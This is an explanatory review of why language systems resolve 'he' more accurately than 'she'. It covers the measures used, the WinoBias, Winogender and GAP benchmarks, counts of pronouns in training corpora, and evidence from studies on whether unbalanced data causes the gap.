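# Male pronoun advantage in language model coreference and the role of unbalanced training data

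## What a male pronoun advantage is and how it is measured

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Correct-Detect*: "Anna looked out the window. She saw that the rain had stopped." Readers link "She" to "Anna" without noticing. A computer system has to identify "Anna" as the antecedent, the expression the pronoun refers to, to work out who saw that the rain had stopped.

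The male pronoun advantage is the tendency of some language systems to find the antecedent of "he" more accurately than that of "she". The usual explanation is that their training text contains far more masculine pronouns than feminine ones. The research is mostly about English, and it concerns pronouns rather than people's genders. Cao and Daumé III (2021), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, warn against treating "she" as equivalent to "female", since a pronoun does not establish a person's gender.

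Coreference errors matter because other tasks depend on coreference results. Cao and Daumé III describe a search engine that ranks a page higher when the page refers to the same person many times, so a page ranks lower if the system cannot resolve its pronouns. They also describe software that extracts facts from job applications, where coreference errors could affect who gets hired. They present these harms as hypothetical because coreference is one component among many and its contribution to any harm is hard to trace.

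*Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization* (2021) found that automatic summaries credited an action to the wrong speaker 36% to 45% less often when the summarizer also received coreference information. Such mistakes are common enough that *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) gives them their own category of factual error. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) reports that resolving coreference in documents improved both retrieval and question answering, with notable gains for smaller models. These findings concern coreference errors in general, not errors on "she" specifically.

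### Interpretation and prediction

Researchers test pronouns in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. One example sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients."

In pronoun interpretation, the system is given a pronoun and identifies whom it refers to. For example, if "she" in "she was overwhelmed" refers to the physician, the correct answer is still the physician when "she" is replaced with "he".

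In pronoun prediction, the tester hides the pronoun ("because ___ was overwhelmed with clients") and compares the probabilities the system gives to "he" and "she". Either word fits the sentence, so favoring "he" is a preference rather than an error. Prediction has a right answer only when earlier text establishes the pronoun. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tests such cases. For example, one sentence mentions an accountant and "her stomach", and the system must then fill in the pronoun in a second sentence about the same accountant.

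A system can favor "he" when predicting a pronoun and still interpret a given "she" correctly. Suppose it gives "he" a probability of 80% and "she" 20%, whichever of two people the pronoun stands for. Suppose also that being overwhelmed with clients fits the physician nine times better than the secretary. Given "she", the odds of physician against secretary are (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.1), or nine to one. Given "he", they are (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.1), also nine to one. The pronoun's probability is the same for both candidates, so it cancels. Interpretation suffers only if the system lowers the probability of "she" more for the right candidate than for the wrong one, or handles "she" worse in some other way, such as linking it to nobody. Real systems may not calculate this way, but the example shows why a preference for "he" in prediction does not imply errors in interpretation.

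*Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) examined the fixed score that a language model (a program that learns to predict words) adds to each word before considering any context. The score was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which makes "he" about five times as likely, other things being equal. The model still matched its pronouns to the men and women mentioned earlier in the sentence. Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model variants, which tended to favor "he" without context. After an introduction that used "her", the models mostly reused the feminine pronoun, but significantly less accurately than they reused the masculine one. Both studies tested which pronoun a model predicts, not whether it can identify whom a given "she" refers to.

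People also show a mismatch between how they produce pronouns and how they interpret them. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found the same mismatch in some language models, more often in larger ones.

Prediction results also depend on the testing method. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, scored the same models once by the probability of each pronoun and once by the text the models wrote. The two scores conflicted on 20.2% of instances. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that the preference for "he" shrinks and the preference for "they" grows when the prompt hints at a test of gender bias. A wrong pronoun alone also doesn't show why the model chose it. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*,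 traced pronoun choice inside several recent models to a mixture of the pronoun the text has attached to the person, the pronoun mentioned last, and the stereotype of the job.

### Accuracy gap, male skew and stereotype gap

The phrase "gender bias" covers at least three measurable things in this literature.

The accuracy gap is accuracy on masculine pronouns minus accuracy on feminine pronouns in comparable sentences. Male skew is a tendency to choose masculine pronouns, whatever the job or role mentioned. The stereotype gap is performance on pro-stereotypical sentences, where the pronoun fits the majority gender of the job it refers to ("she" for a nurse), minus performance on anti-stereotypical sentences, where it does not.

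Each can occur without the others, as in these three invented systems. The first four columns of figures give interpretation accuracy, and the last gives the share of blanks the system fills with "he". The test has equal numbers of "he" and "she" sentences, and half of each fit the stereotype.

| Invented system | "He" | "She" | Fits stereotype | Breaks stereotype | Blanks filled with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
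| A: accuracy gap only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| B: male skew only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| C: stereotype gap only | 85% | 85% | 95% | 75% | 50% |

The word "comparable" in the first definition matters because the choice of test sentences can create an accuracy gap by itself. If system C takes a different test, in which 80% of the "he" sentences but only 20% of the "she" sentences fit the stereotype, it scores 91% on "he" and 79% on "she". The 12-point gap comes from the test, since the system has not changed and has no trouble with "she" as such.

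Male skew without an accuracy gap is not just a theoretical possibility. de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, tested BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in hidden words. When the people in the sentences were Alice and Bob, so that each blank had a right answer, BERT did equally well with masculine and feminine pronouns in the easier half of the test. When the people were a doctor and a receptionist, or some other pair of jobs, it leaned heavily toward "he". (BERT also had a stereotype gap, so it is not a pure case of B.)

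### F1 and the F/M ratio

When a test offers two candidates and the system must pick one, plain accuracy is the most common measure, as Porada (2025) notes in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. In running text a system can also link a pronoun to nobody, and researchers then use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines two figures. Precision is the share of the system's links that are right. Recall is the share of the right links that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

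F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 pronouns each have one correct antecedent, and a system links 60 of them correctly, links 20 to the wrong person and leaves 20 unlinked, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its F1 is about 66.7%. F1 does not show which kind of error was more common. That can matter for "she", because attributing a woman's actions to someone else is a different error from leaving the pronoun unlinked.

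In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) calculated F1 separately for feminine and masculine pronouns and divided the feminine score by the masculine one. A value below 1 for this F/M ratio means that the system resolves masculine pronouns better. For example, an F1 of 60 on feminine pronouns and 75 on masculine ones gives a ratio of 0.80. The ratio measures the relative difference between the scores, so feminine and masculine scores of 90 and 100, which are 10 points apart, give the same ratio of 0.90 as scores of 45 and 50, which are 5 points apart.

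### WinoBias and Winogender

Studies in this literature often use two sets of test sentences from 2018, WinoBias and Winogender. Both are named after Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence has two people identified only by their jobs and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The 40 jobs range from carpenter (2% women in the US labor statistics that the set uses) to secretary (95%). The physician and secretary example above comes from this set. Since 38% of physicians in those statistics were women, the version with "he" is pro-stereotypical and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical. That example is a Type 1 sentence, in which only knowledge of the world shows whom the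 pronoun refers to. In Type 2 sentences, the grammar helps as well: "The receptionist called the doctor and told her about a new patient." A system passes if it is equally accurate on the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions in both types.

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems on WinoBias, and none passed. One followed hand-written rules, one used statistics over hand-chosen features, and one was a neural network. On average, F1 was 21.1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and WinoBias became known for this stereotype gap. The neural system, the best available at the time, had an F1 of 76.0 on Type 1 sentences when the pronoun fit the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't.

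Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) published Winogender, a set of sentences that each mention a person identified by their job, one other person and a pronoun. One sentence begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though" and ends either "she knew it was too late", where "she" refers to the paramedic, or "she was already dead", where "she" refers to the passenger. Each sentence also has versions with "he" and "they", and with "someone" in place of the passenger. Sixty jobs, two endings, two forms of the other person and three pronouns make 720 sentences. Changing the pronoun should never change who it refers to. Ten crowdworkers judged each sentence, and the majority chose the intended person in 718 cases.

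Rudinger and colleagues also tested a rule-based, a statistical and a neural system on pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". The rule-based system gave different answers in 68% of these pairs, the statistical one in 28% and the neural one in 13%. All three linked "he" to the job more often than "she". The rates were 72% against 29% for the rule-based system, 71% against 63% for the statistical one and 87% against 80% for the neural one.

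The researchers also split accuracy by pronoun and by whether the majority gender of the job pointed toward the right person or the wrong one. Averaging their figures gives both an accuracy gap and a stereotype gap, in percentage points:

| System tested by Rudinger and colleagues | Accuracy gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| Statistical | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| Neural | 4.2 | 8.3 |

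The stereotype gap was the larger of the two gaps for both systems that learned from examples. But neither system was good at the task. The neural system averaged 48% on "he" and 44% on "she", below the 50% it would have scored by always choosing the job.

*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports that some Winogender sentence pairs were not properly parallel, and that only 4 of the 120 templates used "him" or "her" as an object, a form that systems find harder. On its corrected and balanced set, F1 fell by 10 points on average. WinoBias and Winogender are still used, but not always for coreference resolution. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) used both to compare the probabilities of "him" and "her", which is a prediction task, so a "WinoBias result" can refer to either coreference resolution or prediction.

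### The causal claim

The claim under test is that systems interpret "he" more accurately than "she" because their training text contains many more masculine pronouns. Webster and colleagues were not surprised by a large gap in one system, since masculine examples dominated its training corpus, but they left the analysis of causes to others. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues also blamed unbalanced text for male skew, and Zhao and colleagues blamed it for the stereotype gap. One imbalance might cause all three, but evidence that it causes one is not evidence that it causes the others.

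Unbalanced text can enter a system through a reference list as well as through training. In the 2018 results, the rule-based system had the largest accuracy gap on Winogender, even though it did not learn from training examples. It consulted a list of how often each noun occurs as masculine or feminine in web news. In that list, about 5% of mentions of "manager" were feminine, while 38.5% of US managers were women. None of the three systems treated managers as female.

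Counts of pronouns in training corpora can show that the data are unbalanced, but not what effect the imbalance has. Accuracy on real text can show a gap between male and female pronouns, but the sentences that contain "she" may simply be harder. Controlled sentences avoid this problem by changing only the pronoun, but they leave the training text unchanged. The most direct test of whether the imbalance causes the gap is to change the balance of the training text and measure the gap again. Attempts to repair the gap can also help if they change one thing at a time. Zhao and colleagues closed most of the stereotype gap on WinoBias by replacing names with neutral labels, correcting the word lists and word representations that the systems relied on, and adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text, so their full repair doesn't by itself show that balancing the pronouns made the difference.

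## How unbalanced training text is, and how that could cause errors

A coreference system can learn about pronouns from two kinds of text. Annotated coreference data are small collections of documents in which people have marked the correct links, so a system can learn the task directly from them. Pretraining text is a far larger body of ordinary, unannotated writing, mostly from the web, from which a language model learns to predict words. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in both, by ratios that range from less than 2:1 to more than 7:1.

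### Annotated coreference data

OntoNotes, the largest and most widely used annotated collection, supplied the training examples for the neural systems in the 2018 tests. Webster and colleagues report that feminine pronouns make up less than 25% of the gendered pronouns in its test set and less than 20% in its training set. In WikiCoref, a set of 30 annotated Wikipedia articles, they make up 12%. Even in older collections of invented puzzle sentences, whose writers could choose any pronoun, only 27% to 33% of the pronouns are feminine.

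Part of the imbalance on Wikipedia arises because fewer than 15% of its biographical pages are about women. When Webster and colleagues searched Wikipedia for ambiguous pronouns, they found nine masculine ones for every feminine one. The feminine examples also differed in content from the masculine ones. Many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in film and television, and the passages often mentioned one woman under two names, such as a stage name and a married name.

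Feminine pronouns also refer to fewer women than their totals suggest. In the OntoNotes test set, Webster and colleagues counted 2,091 pairings of a masculine pronoun with a name and 1,095 pairings of a feminine pronoun with a name, so 34% were feminine. But the masculine pairings come from 403 groups of linked mentions, and the feminine ones from only 104, where each group is roughly one person in one document. A score on feminine pronouns in this test set therefore depends on about a hundred people, and a few long passages about one woman can change it.

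Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people whom OntoNotes refers to with a gendered pronoun are male. They also found that, across the collection's genres, male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. These imbalances multiply, so if male mentions outnumber female ones by four to one, male mentions with a job title outnumber female mentions with one by more than eight to one.

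### Pretraining text

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) counts pronouns in three pretraining datasets: C4 (filtered web text), OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users linked to), and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and other sources). "He" outnumbers "she" in all three.

Hossain and colleagues describe these numbers as document counts in the methods section and the table's caption, but as counts of single words in the discussion. They are almost certainly word counts. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) examined OpenWebText2, a later and larger version of OpenWebText, and found that 52.5% of its 16.6 million documents, or about 8.7 million, contain a masculine pronoun. The smaller OpenWebText can hardly have 15.8 million documents with "he", the figure Hossain and colleagues give.

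Other researchers have used different units. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted the sentences that contain each pronoun. Esiobu and colleagues counted documents and also cite the document shares that Google published for the training text of PaLM, its 2022 language model. Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, counted documents in a large collection of company filings.

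| Text | Unit | "He" | "She" | "He" for each "she" | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Words | 552.7M | 348.0M | 1.6 | Hossain and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | Words | 15.8M | 5.5M | 2.9 | Hossain and colleagues |
| The Pile | Words | 161.9M | 68.0M | 2.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| BooksCorpus | Sentences | 18.7M | 13.5M | 1.4 | Tan and Celis |
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark (news) | Sentences | 5.37M | 1.62M | 3.3 | Tan and Celis |
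| Wikipedia | Sentences | 16.3M | 4.82M | 3.4 | Tan and Celis |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | Documents | 47.9% | 26.6% | 1.8 | Esiobu and colleagues |
| OpenWebText2 | Documents | 52.5% | 23.6% | 2.2 | Esiobu and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | Documents | 39.5% | 14.4% | 2.7 | Esiobu and colleagues |
| Hacker News | Documents | 27.3% | 7.2% | 3.8 | Esiobu and colleagues |
| PaLM training text | Documents | 30% | 14% | 2.1 | Google |
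| Company filings that contain "he", "she" or "they" | Documents | 48.5% | 29.8% | 1.6 | Wang and Levy |

The size of the imbalance depends on the unit counted. Wikipedia's male-to-female ratio is 3.4 by sentences and 2.7 by documents, probably because a long article about a man counts only once in a document count. A language model learns from every word, so document counts probably understate the imbalance in its training text.

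The kind of writing makes a larger difference. BooksCorpus, which is largely fiction, is much closer to balance than news or Wikipedia. BERT, which leaned heavily toward "he" for doctors and receptionists in the test by de Vassimon Manela and colleagues, was trained on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus. Their combined sentence counts give about 1.9 masculine sentences for each feminine one, so a strong lean toward "he" can appear in a model whose training text was less unbalanced than Wikipedia.

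Feminine words in general are not scarce. Esiobu and colleagues found "female" in 3.5% of Common Crawl documents and "male" in 2.7%. They suggest that writers specify "female" because they treat male as the default. If so, the same habit would produce both the shortage of feminine pronouns and the frequent use of "female".

Few developers publish their newest training text, so recent counts come from open collections. One of them, a German newspaper collection released in 2025, is nearly balanced between men and women in its 2023 articles. *taz2024full* (2025) lists 9,088 people with masculine pronouns and 8,073 with feminine ones in those articles, although the men receive 21% more mentions in total.

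In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) counted gendered words in the 2.1 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Fine-tuning is the later stage in which developers train a model on example requests and answers. The examples contained 2,412,130 feminine words and 2,239,724 masculine ones, a feminine surplus of 7.7%. These totals are approximate because the word lists, which cover pronouns, family terms and titles, include a few entries with other meanings, such as "miss" and "pop". Still, not all modern training data has a general shortage of feminine words.

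### Pronouns and jobs in the same text

Training text can be balanced overall but still unbalanced around jobs. In the same OLMo 3 data, Gadhia and colleagues found that mentions of jobs were mostly male, both across the 284 occupations they searched for and for most of the 15 they studied closely.

Pretraining text is also unbalanced. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the text used to train the first OLMo model. They looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with feminine words than with masculine ones. The most feminine was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

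Tan and Celis counted how often each pronoun shares a sentence with one of the WinoBias jobs. Their percentages make it possible to work out how many sentences contain "he" for each one that contains "she":

| Text | All sentences | With a job held mostly by men | With a job held mostly by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

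Even next to jobs that women mostly hold, "he" is the more common pronoun. (A pronoun that shares a sentence with a job doesn't always refer to the person who holds it, so these ratios are only a rough guide.)

### How base rates affect prediction

An imbalance in training text could lead to errors in at least three ways. The simplest involves the base rate, which is how often each pronoun occurs before any context is considered. Suppose a model has to fill a blank in some context *c*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "he" in that context is P(he) × P(c | he) / P(c), and the probability of "she" is P(she) × P(c | she) / P(c). Dividing one by the other removes P(c):

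P(he | c) / P(she | c) = [P(he) / P(she)] × [P(c | he) / P(c | she)]

The final odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the evidence ratio, which measures how much better the context fits one pronoun than the other.

In the Pile, the odds before considering context are 161.9 to 68.0, or 2.38 to one, for "he". If the context fits "she" twice as well as "he", the final odds are 2.38 × 1/2, or 1.19 to one, for "he". The probability of "she" is then 1 / (1 + 1.19), or about 46%, so a model that always picks the more likely word would write "he" even though the context fits "she" better. With C4's odds of 1.59 to one, the same context would give "she" a probability of about 56%, and the model would write "she".

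The base rate matters less as the evidence gets stronger. If the context fits "she" a hundred times better than "he", as it might after "my sister", the probability of "she" is about 98% even with the Pile's base rate. So the base rate should cause errors mainly where the context gives little evidence about gender, or where the model fails to use the context.

In interpretation the base rate cancels, as in the earlier example of the physician and the secretary. For any two candidates, A and B:

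P(A | she) / P(B | she) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(she | A) / P(she | B)]

If "she" becomes half as common everywhere, both P(she | A) and P(she | B) fall by half and their ratio stays the same.

Some systems may be an exception because they leave a pronoun unlinked unless the best candidate's score passes a fixed threshold. If a pronoun's rarity lowers the scores of all its candidates, these systems still rank the candidates correctly but leave more instances of "she" unlinked.

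### Too few examples of "she"

The imbalance could also mean that a system sees too few examples of "she". To link "she" to the right person, a system has to learn which kinds of names, nouns and sentence structures go with it. If it sees four times as many examples of "he", it may learn to link "he" more accurately.

This explanation depends on the absolute number of examples, which the base rate does not. Suppose that a system's error rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, and that 1,000 examples of "she" and 4,000 of "he" give error rates of 20% and 10%. With a hundred times as much text in the same proportions, the error rates fall to 2% and 1%. The gap shrinks from ten points to one, although the text is exactly as unbalanced as before. (Real learning curves vary, but most of them flatten.)

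A system that learns to link pronouns from OntoNotes could therefore plausibly have too few examples of "she" to learn from. This is less plausible for a model trained on the Pile, which contains 68 million instances of "she". Such a model could still have too few examples of certain types, such as "she" referring to a sheriff.

How many examples of a pronoun a system needs also depends on how much it can learn from the other pronoun. "He" and "she" behave the same way in English grammar, so most of what a system learns about one should apply to the other. An exception is "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". A system has to tell these two uses apart, which could make feminine pronouns harder even in perfectly balanced text, so an accuracy gap doesn't prove a shortage of examples.

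### Too few women in roles

The remaining explanation is what the text says about women, rather than how often it mentions them. If "she" rarely refers to an engineer or a sheriff in the training text, a system may be less likely to link "she" to those nouns.

The base rate does not cancel here, because the candidates differ in how often they appear with "she". In sentence counts from the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, "she" accounts for about 16% of the gendered pronouns next to male-dominated jobs and 31% of those next to female-dominated jobs. Suppose a system treats these shares as P(she | job), and a sentence contains one job of each type, both equally plausible. Given "she", the system favors the female-dominated job by 31 to 16, or nearly two to one. Given "he", it favors the male-dominated job by only 84 to 69, or 1.2 to one, because "he" is common next to both types of job and is therefore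 weaker evidence of which one is meant.

If systems work anything like this, jobs should influence their interpretation of "she" more than of "he". The influence helps when "she" refers to a nurse and hurts when it refers to a sheriff. In a test with equal numbers of both cases, systems could show a large stereotype gap on "she" and a small one on "he", with little difference in average accuracy between the two pronouns.

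An overall disadvantage for "she" is more likely when the choice is between a job and a name. Suppose the candidates are a sheriff and a woman called Anna, whose name goes with "she" 98% of the time. If the pronoun is "she", the shares above give the sheriff a probability of 14%. If the other candidate is a man called Bob and the pronoun is "he", the sheriff gets 46%. The system is therefore much less likely to link "she" to the sheriff than to link "he" to the sheriff, though it would also be right more often when "she" is Anna. All three systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested on Winogender similarly linked "she" to the job less often than "he".

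### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about interpretation and prediction, about named people, and about larger models.

| Explanation | Larger models and more text | People with clearly gendered names | Neutral nouns such as "engineer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low base rate of "she" | The lean toward "he" weakens if models use context better, but more text alone does not remove it | Little effect, because the name outweighs the base rate | "He" is predicted too often for every role, with no accuracy gap in interpretation from this alone |
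| Too few examples of "she" | The accuracy gap shrinks as examples accumulate | An accuracy gap remains | An accuracy gap of similar size |
| Too few women in roles | More text of the same kind repeats the association | No accuracy gap between two named women and two named men | "She" is linked less readily to most roles, especially those the text gives to men |

Sentences with only named people therefore help tell the explanations apart. If a system resolves "he" between two men more accurately than "she" between two women, job associations can't be the main reason, and the base rate should cancel out because both candidates have the same gender. The remaining explanations are that the system had too few training examples with "she", or that the sentences differ in some other way.

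The explanations can also combine. A small annotated collection might contain too few examples of "she" to train a system well, while the system's pretrained model associates certain jobs with men or women. Fixing only one of these problems would then leave part of the gap.

### Do models reproduce the imbalance in what they write?

If pronoun counts explained model behavior well, a model's output should follow its training text. Thaler and colleagues had the first OLMo model, which was trained on Dolma, continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and checked whether each continuation used masculine or feminine words. The links between jobs and gender in its output correlated strongly with those in Dolma, but were stronger. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 means only one gender appears, the average was 0.25 in the sampled text and 0.35 in the output.

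A model that always picks the most likely word would exaggerate in this way, since it would turn a 54% preference for "he" into "he" every time. But Thaler and colleagues found the exaggeration under all their settings, including one where the model chose words in proportion to their probabilities. So the method of picking words does not explain all of the exaggeration.

After fine-tuning, one version of the model came closer to the real share of women in each job, and another overrepresented women in most jobs. In the fine-tuning text for both, gendered references near jobs were still 61% male and 39% female, although that was more balanced than in Dolma.

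OLMo 3's output departs further from the counts in its training text. Gadhia and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version for short stories about workers without specifying the workers' gender. Even before fine-tuning, women made up a larger share of the characters than of the US workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. Three successive stages of further training then raised the odds of a female character to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the original model. If half the stories about a job were originally about women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%.

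The researchers concluded that the 7.7% surplus of feminine words was too small to explain this increase. The job mentions in the fine-tuning data leaned male, so they should have had the opposite effect. Occupation still had the largest effect, and carpenters and mechanics remained mostly men. The result suggests that a model can lose or even reverse a general male skew while keeping its job stereotypes.

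The two OLMo studies are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Gadhia and colleagues invited the model to fill in details such as name and gender, Thaler and colleagues did not, and the two models were pretrained on different text. But both studies show that later training can shift the gender of a model's characters by more than word counts would predict. Esiobu and colleagues likewise found no strong link between how often demographic terms appear in training collections and how biased models are, although the models they compared were not trained on those exact collections.

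Another way to test the base-rate explanation is to compare models of different sizes trained on the same text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced Ettin, a family of openly trained models in several sizes, and tested which pronouns they predicted for blanks in Winogender sentences. Larger models predicted feminine pronouns more often, though this trend was clear only in models that predict the next word and was erratic in models that fill in blanks. Both types still leaned strongly toward "he". These results roughly fit the base-rate explanation if larger models make better use of context, but the tests measured pronoun prediction rather than coreference, and the coreference task itself was too hard for most of the smaller models.

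### Looking for a masculine default inside models

Output alone can't show whether a model has identified that a pronoun refers to a man or has defaulted to "he". *Analysing Neural Language Models* tried to distinguish these cases in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. An LSTM is a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and was common before transformers.

The researchers split the score of each possible next word into the contributions of a chosen word earlier in the sentence, the other words, and fixed terms in the network that don't depend on the sentence. They applied this to sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". One version of the sentences used gendered nouns such as "king" and "bride", and another used stereotyped jobs. Each version had 500 sentences for each combination of male and female subject and object.

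One study found that masculine was the default, built into the network's weights, and that the gender of the words in the sentence mattered mainly for feminine pronouns. Verbs showed the same asymmetry, with singular as the default and plural depending on evidence from the subject. The masculine default therefore seems to be part of a general pattern in which the network stored one form as the normal case and learned when to use the other.

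If the network defaults to "he", its accuracy on "he" would overstate how well it follows male characters. When it loses track of a man mentioned earlier, it is still likely to write "he" and be right by luck. It is also likely to write "he" when it loses track of a woman, which would be wrong.

Evidence from transformers is less clear, partly because most studies examine how a model uses a gender cue rather than what it does without one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes work by Mathwin and colleagues on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They used prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he", and removed connections from the model to find which ones the prediction depended on.

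In the remaining network, or circuit, a first-layer attention head (a component that moves information between words) processes the name. Two heads in the middle layers carry the name's gender to the word "is", and two heads in later layers carry it from there to the prediction. Layers that process each word separately also contribute substantially. The circuit explains how "Dave" leads to "he", but a prompt that contains a name can't show much about which pronoun the model uses by default.

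In *Beyond Components* (2025), researchers identified directions in a model's internal calculations that carry gender and replaced the values along them with averages from prompts of the opposite gender. When they amplified the replacement values, the model almost always changed "he" to "she" and vice versa. Before the swap, the model's score for the correct pronoun exceeded its score for the other by about 2.5 on masculine prompts and 2.8 on feminine ones.

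A masculine default would add to the starting margin on masculine prompts and subtract from it on feminine ones. If the cues in both sets of prompts were equally strong, a default would have made the masculine margin larger, but it was slightly smaller. The feminine cues may have been stronger, which would hide a default. Still, there was no sign of one large enough to affect the answer when the prompt made the gender clear.

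The newest work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), also starts from a clear cue. It traced how a model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers reduced the calculation to 150 small components that matter for this word, with two main pathways leading to "her". This account is incomplete, because the probability fell to 0.443 when they set the remaining components to do the most damage.

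"Princess" is feminine by definition, whereas "nurse" is feminine only by stereotype. *GKnow* (2026) calls these factual and stereotypical gender and examines how entangled they are inside models. If they are entangled, removing a model's stereotype about nurses could also make it worse at treating "princess" as feminine.

The best evidence that a masculine default causes errors comes from speech translation. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but in Italian "become" has to be "diventato" for a man or "diventata" for a woman. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems trained on a single public collection to translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. For the words they examined, the masculine form averaged 68% to 72% of occurrences in the training text, close to the balance of "he"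 and "she" in the Pile.

In 173 of the 197 cases where the main system produced a feminine form in Spanish, the masculine form of that word was more common in the training data, so the systems were not copying the counts word by word. Conti and colleagues concluded that they had learned a broad masculine preference instead. To isolate it, the researchers blanked out the audio, so that the part of the system that writes the translation could use only the patterns it had learned. It strongly favored masculine forms. With the audio restored, the speaker's voice could override that preference.

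The main system chose the right form for 91% to 94% of masculine words and 77% to 81% of feminine ones, depending on the language. A second type of system was less accurate overall, at 73% to 77% for masculine words and 39% to 50% for feminine ones, and the gap between masculine and feminine was wider in every language. This fits the base-rate explanation well, since a default should cause the most errors in a system that makes poor use of the evidence. But choosing between "diventato" and "diventata" is prediction, so these errors don't show that a masculine default makes systems worse at interpreting "she".

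## Accuracy on real text: the GAP and OntoNotes results

In 2018 Webster and colleagues published GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages that directly tests how systems interpret pronouns. Each passage has a pronoun and two marked names of the same gender. In "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison," the system should link "her" to Kathleen rather than Theresa.

Both candidates are named people of the same gender, so lower scores on the feminine passages would point to too few training examples of "she" or to harder passages, rather than to base rates or job stereotypes.

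### How Webster and colleagues built GAP

The researchers searched Wikipedia for three patterns: two names followed by a pronoun, a pronoun between two names, and a pronoun followed by two names. They tried to exclude passages where a third person of the right gender came between the pronoun and the two names, though some got through, including the one with Myra. Third names could also appear elsewhere in the passage.

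Passages with masculine pronouns outnumbered those with feminine pronouns nine to one in the raw results, so the researchers kept a much larger share of the feminine ones. They took at most three passages of each gender from any Wikipedia page, and they balanced the set so that the correct name came first about as often as second. Three workers then labeled each of 8,604 passages. All three agreed on 73%, and two agreed on another 25%.

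In 1,016 passages, the workers decided that both names belonged to the person the pronoun referred to. The researchers dropped these passages. Many were feminine, so the researchers also had to drop masculine passages to restore the balance. After further cleaning, 4,454 passages remained, half masculine and half feminine. Each has two names, which makes 8,908 pairs of a pronoun and a name. In 490 passages, the pronoun refers to neither name.

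GAP's development and test sets have 2,000 passages each, and the remaining passages are for tuning. Systems have to find the names themselves. Linking the pronoun to the correct name counts as right, and linking it to the other marked name counts as wrong.

### Scores on GAP and OntoNotes

Webster and colleagues tested four freely available systems, a rule-based one from 2013 and three neural networks released by Clark and Manning in 2015, Wiseman and colleagues in 2016, and Lee and colleagues in 2017. The networks were trained on OntoNotes, and the rule-based system was built for the same collection. They also scored all four systems on the OntoNotes test set, counting only links between pronouns and names. The table gives F1 scores for GAP and OntoNotes, with the GAP scores taken from its development set.

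| System | GAP, "he" | GAP, "she" | F/M ratio | OntoNotes, "he" | OntoNotes, "she" | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 2013 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning, 2015 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2016 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 61.9 | 58.0 | 0.94 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2017 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 68.9 | 51.9 | 0.75 |

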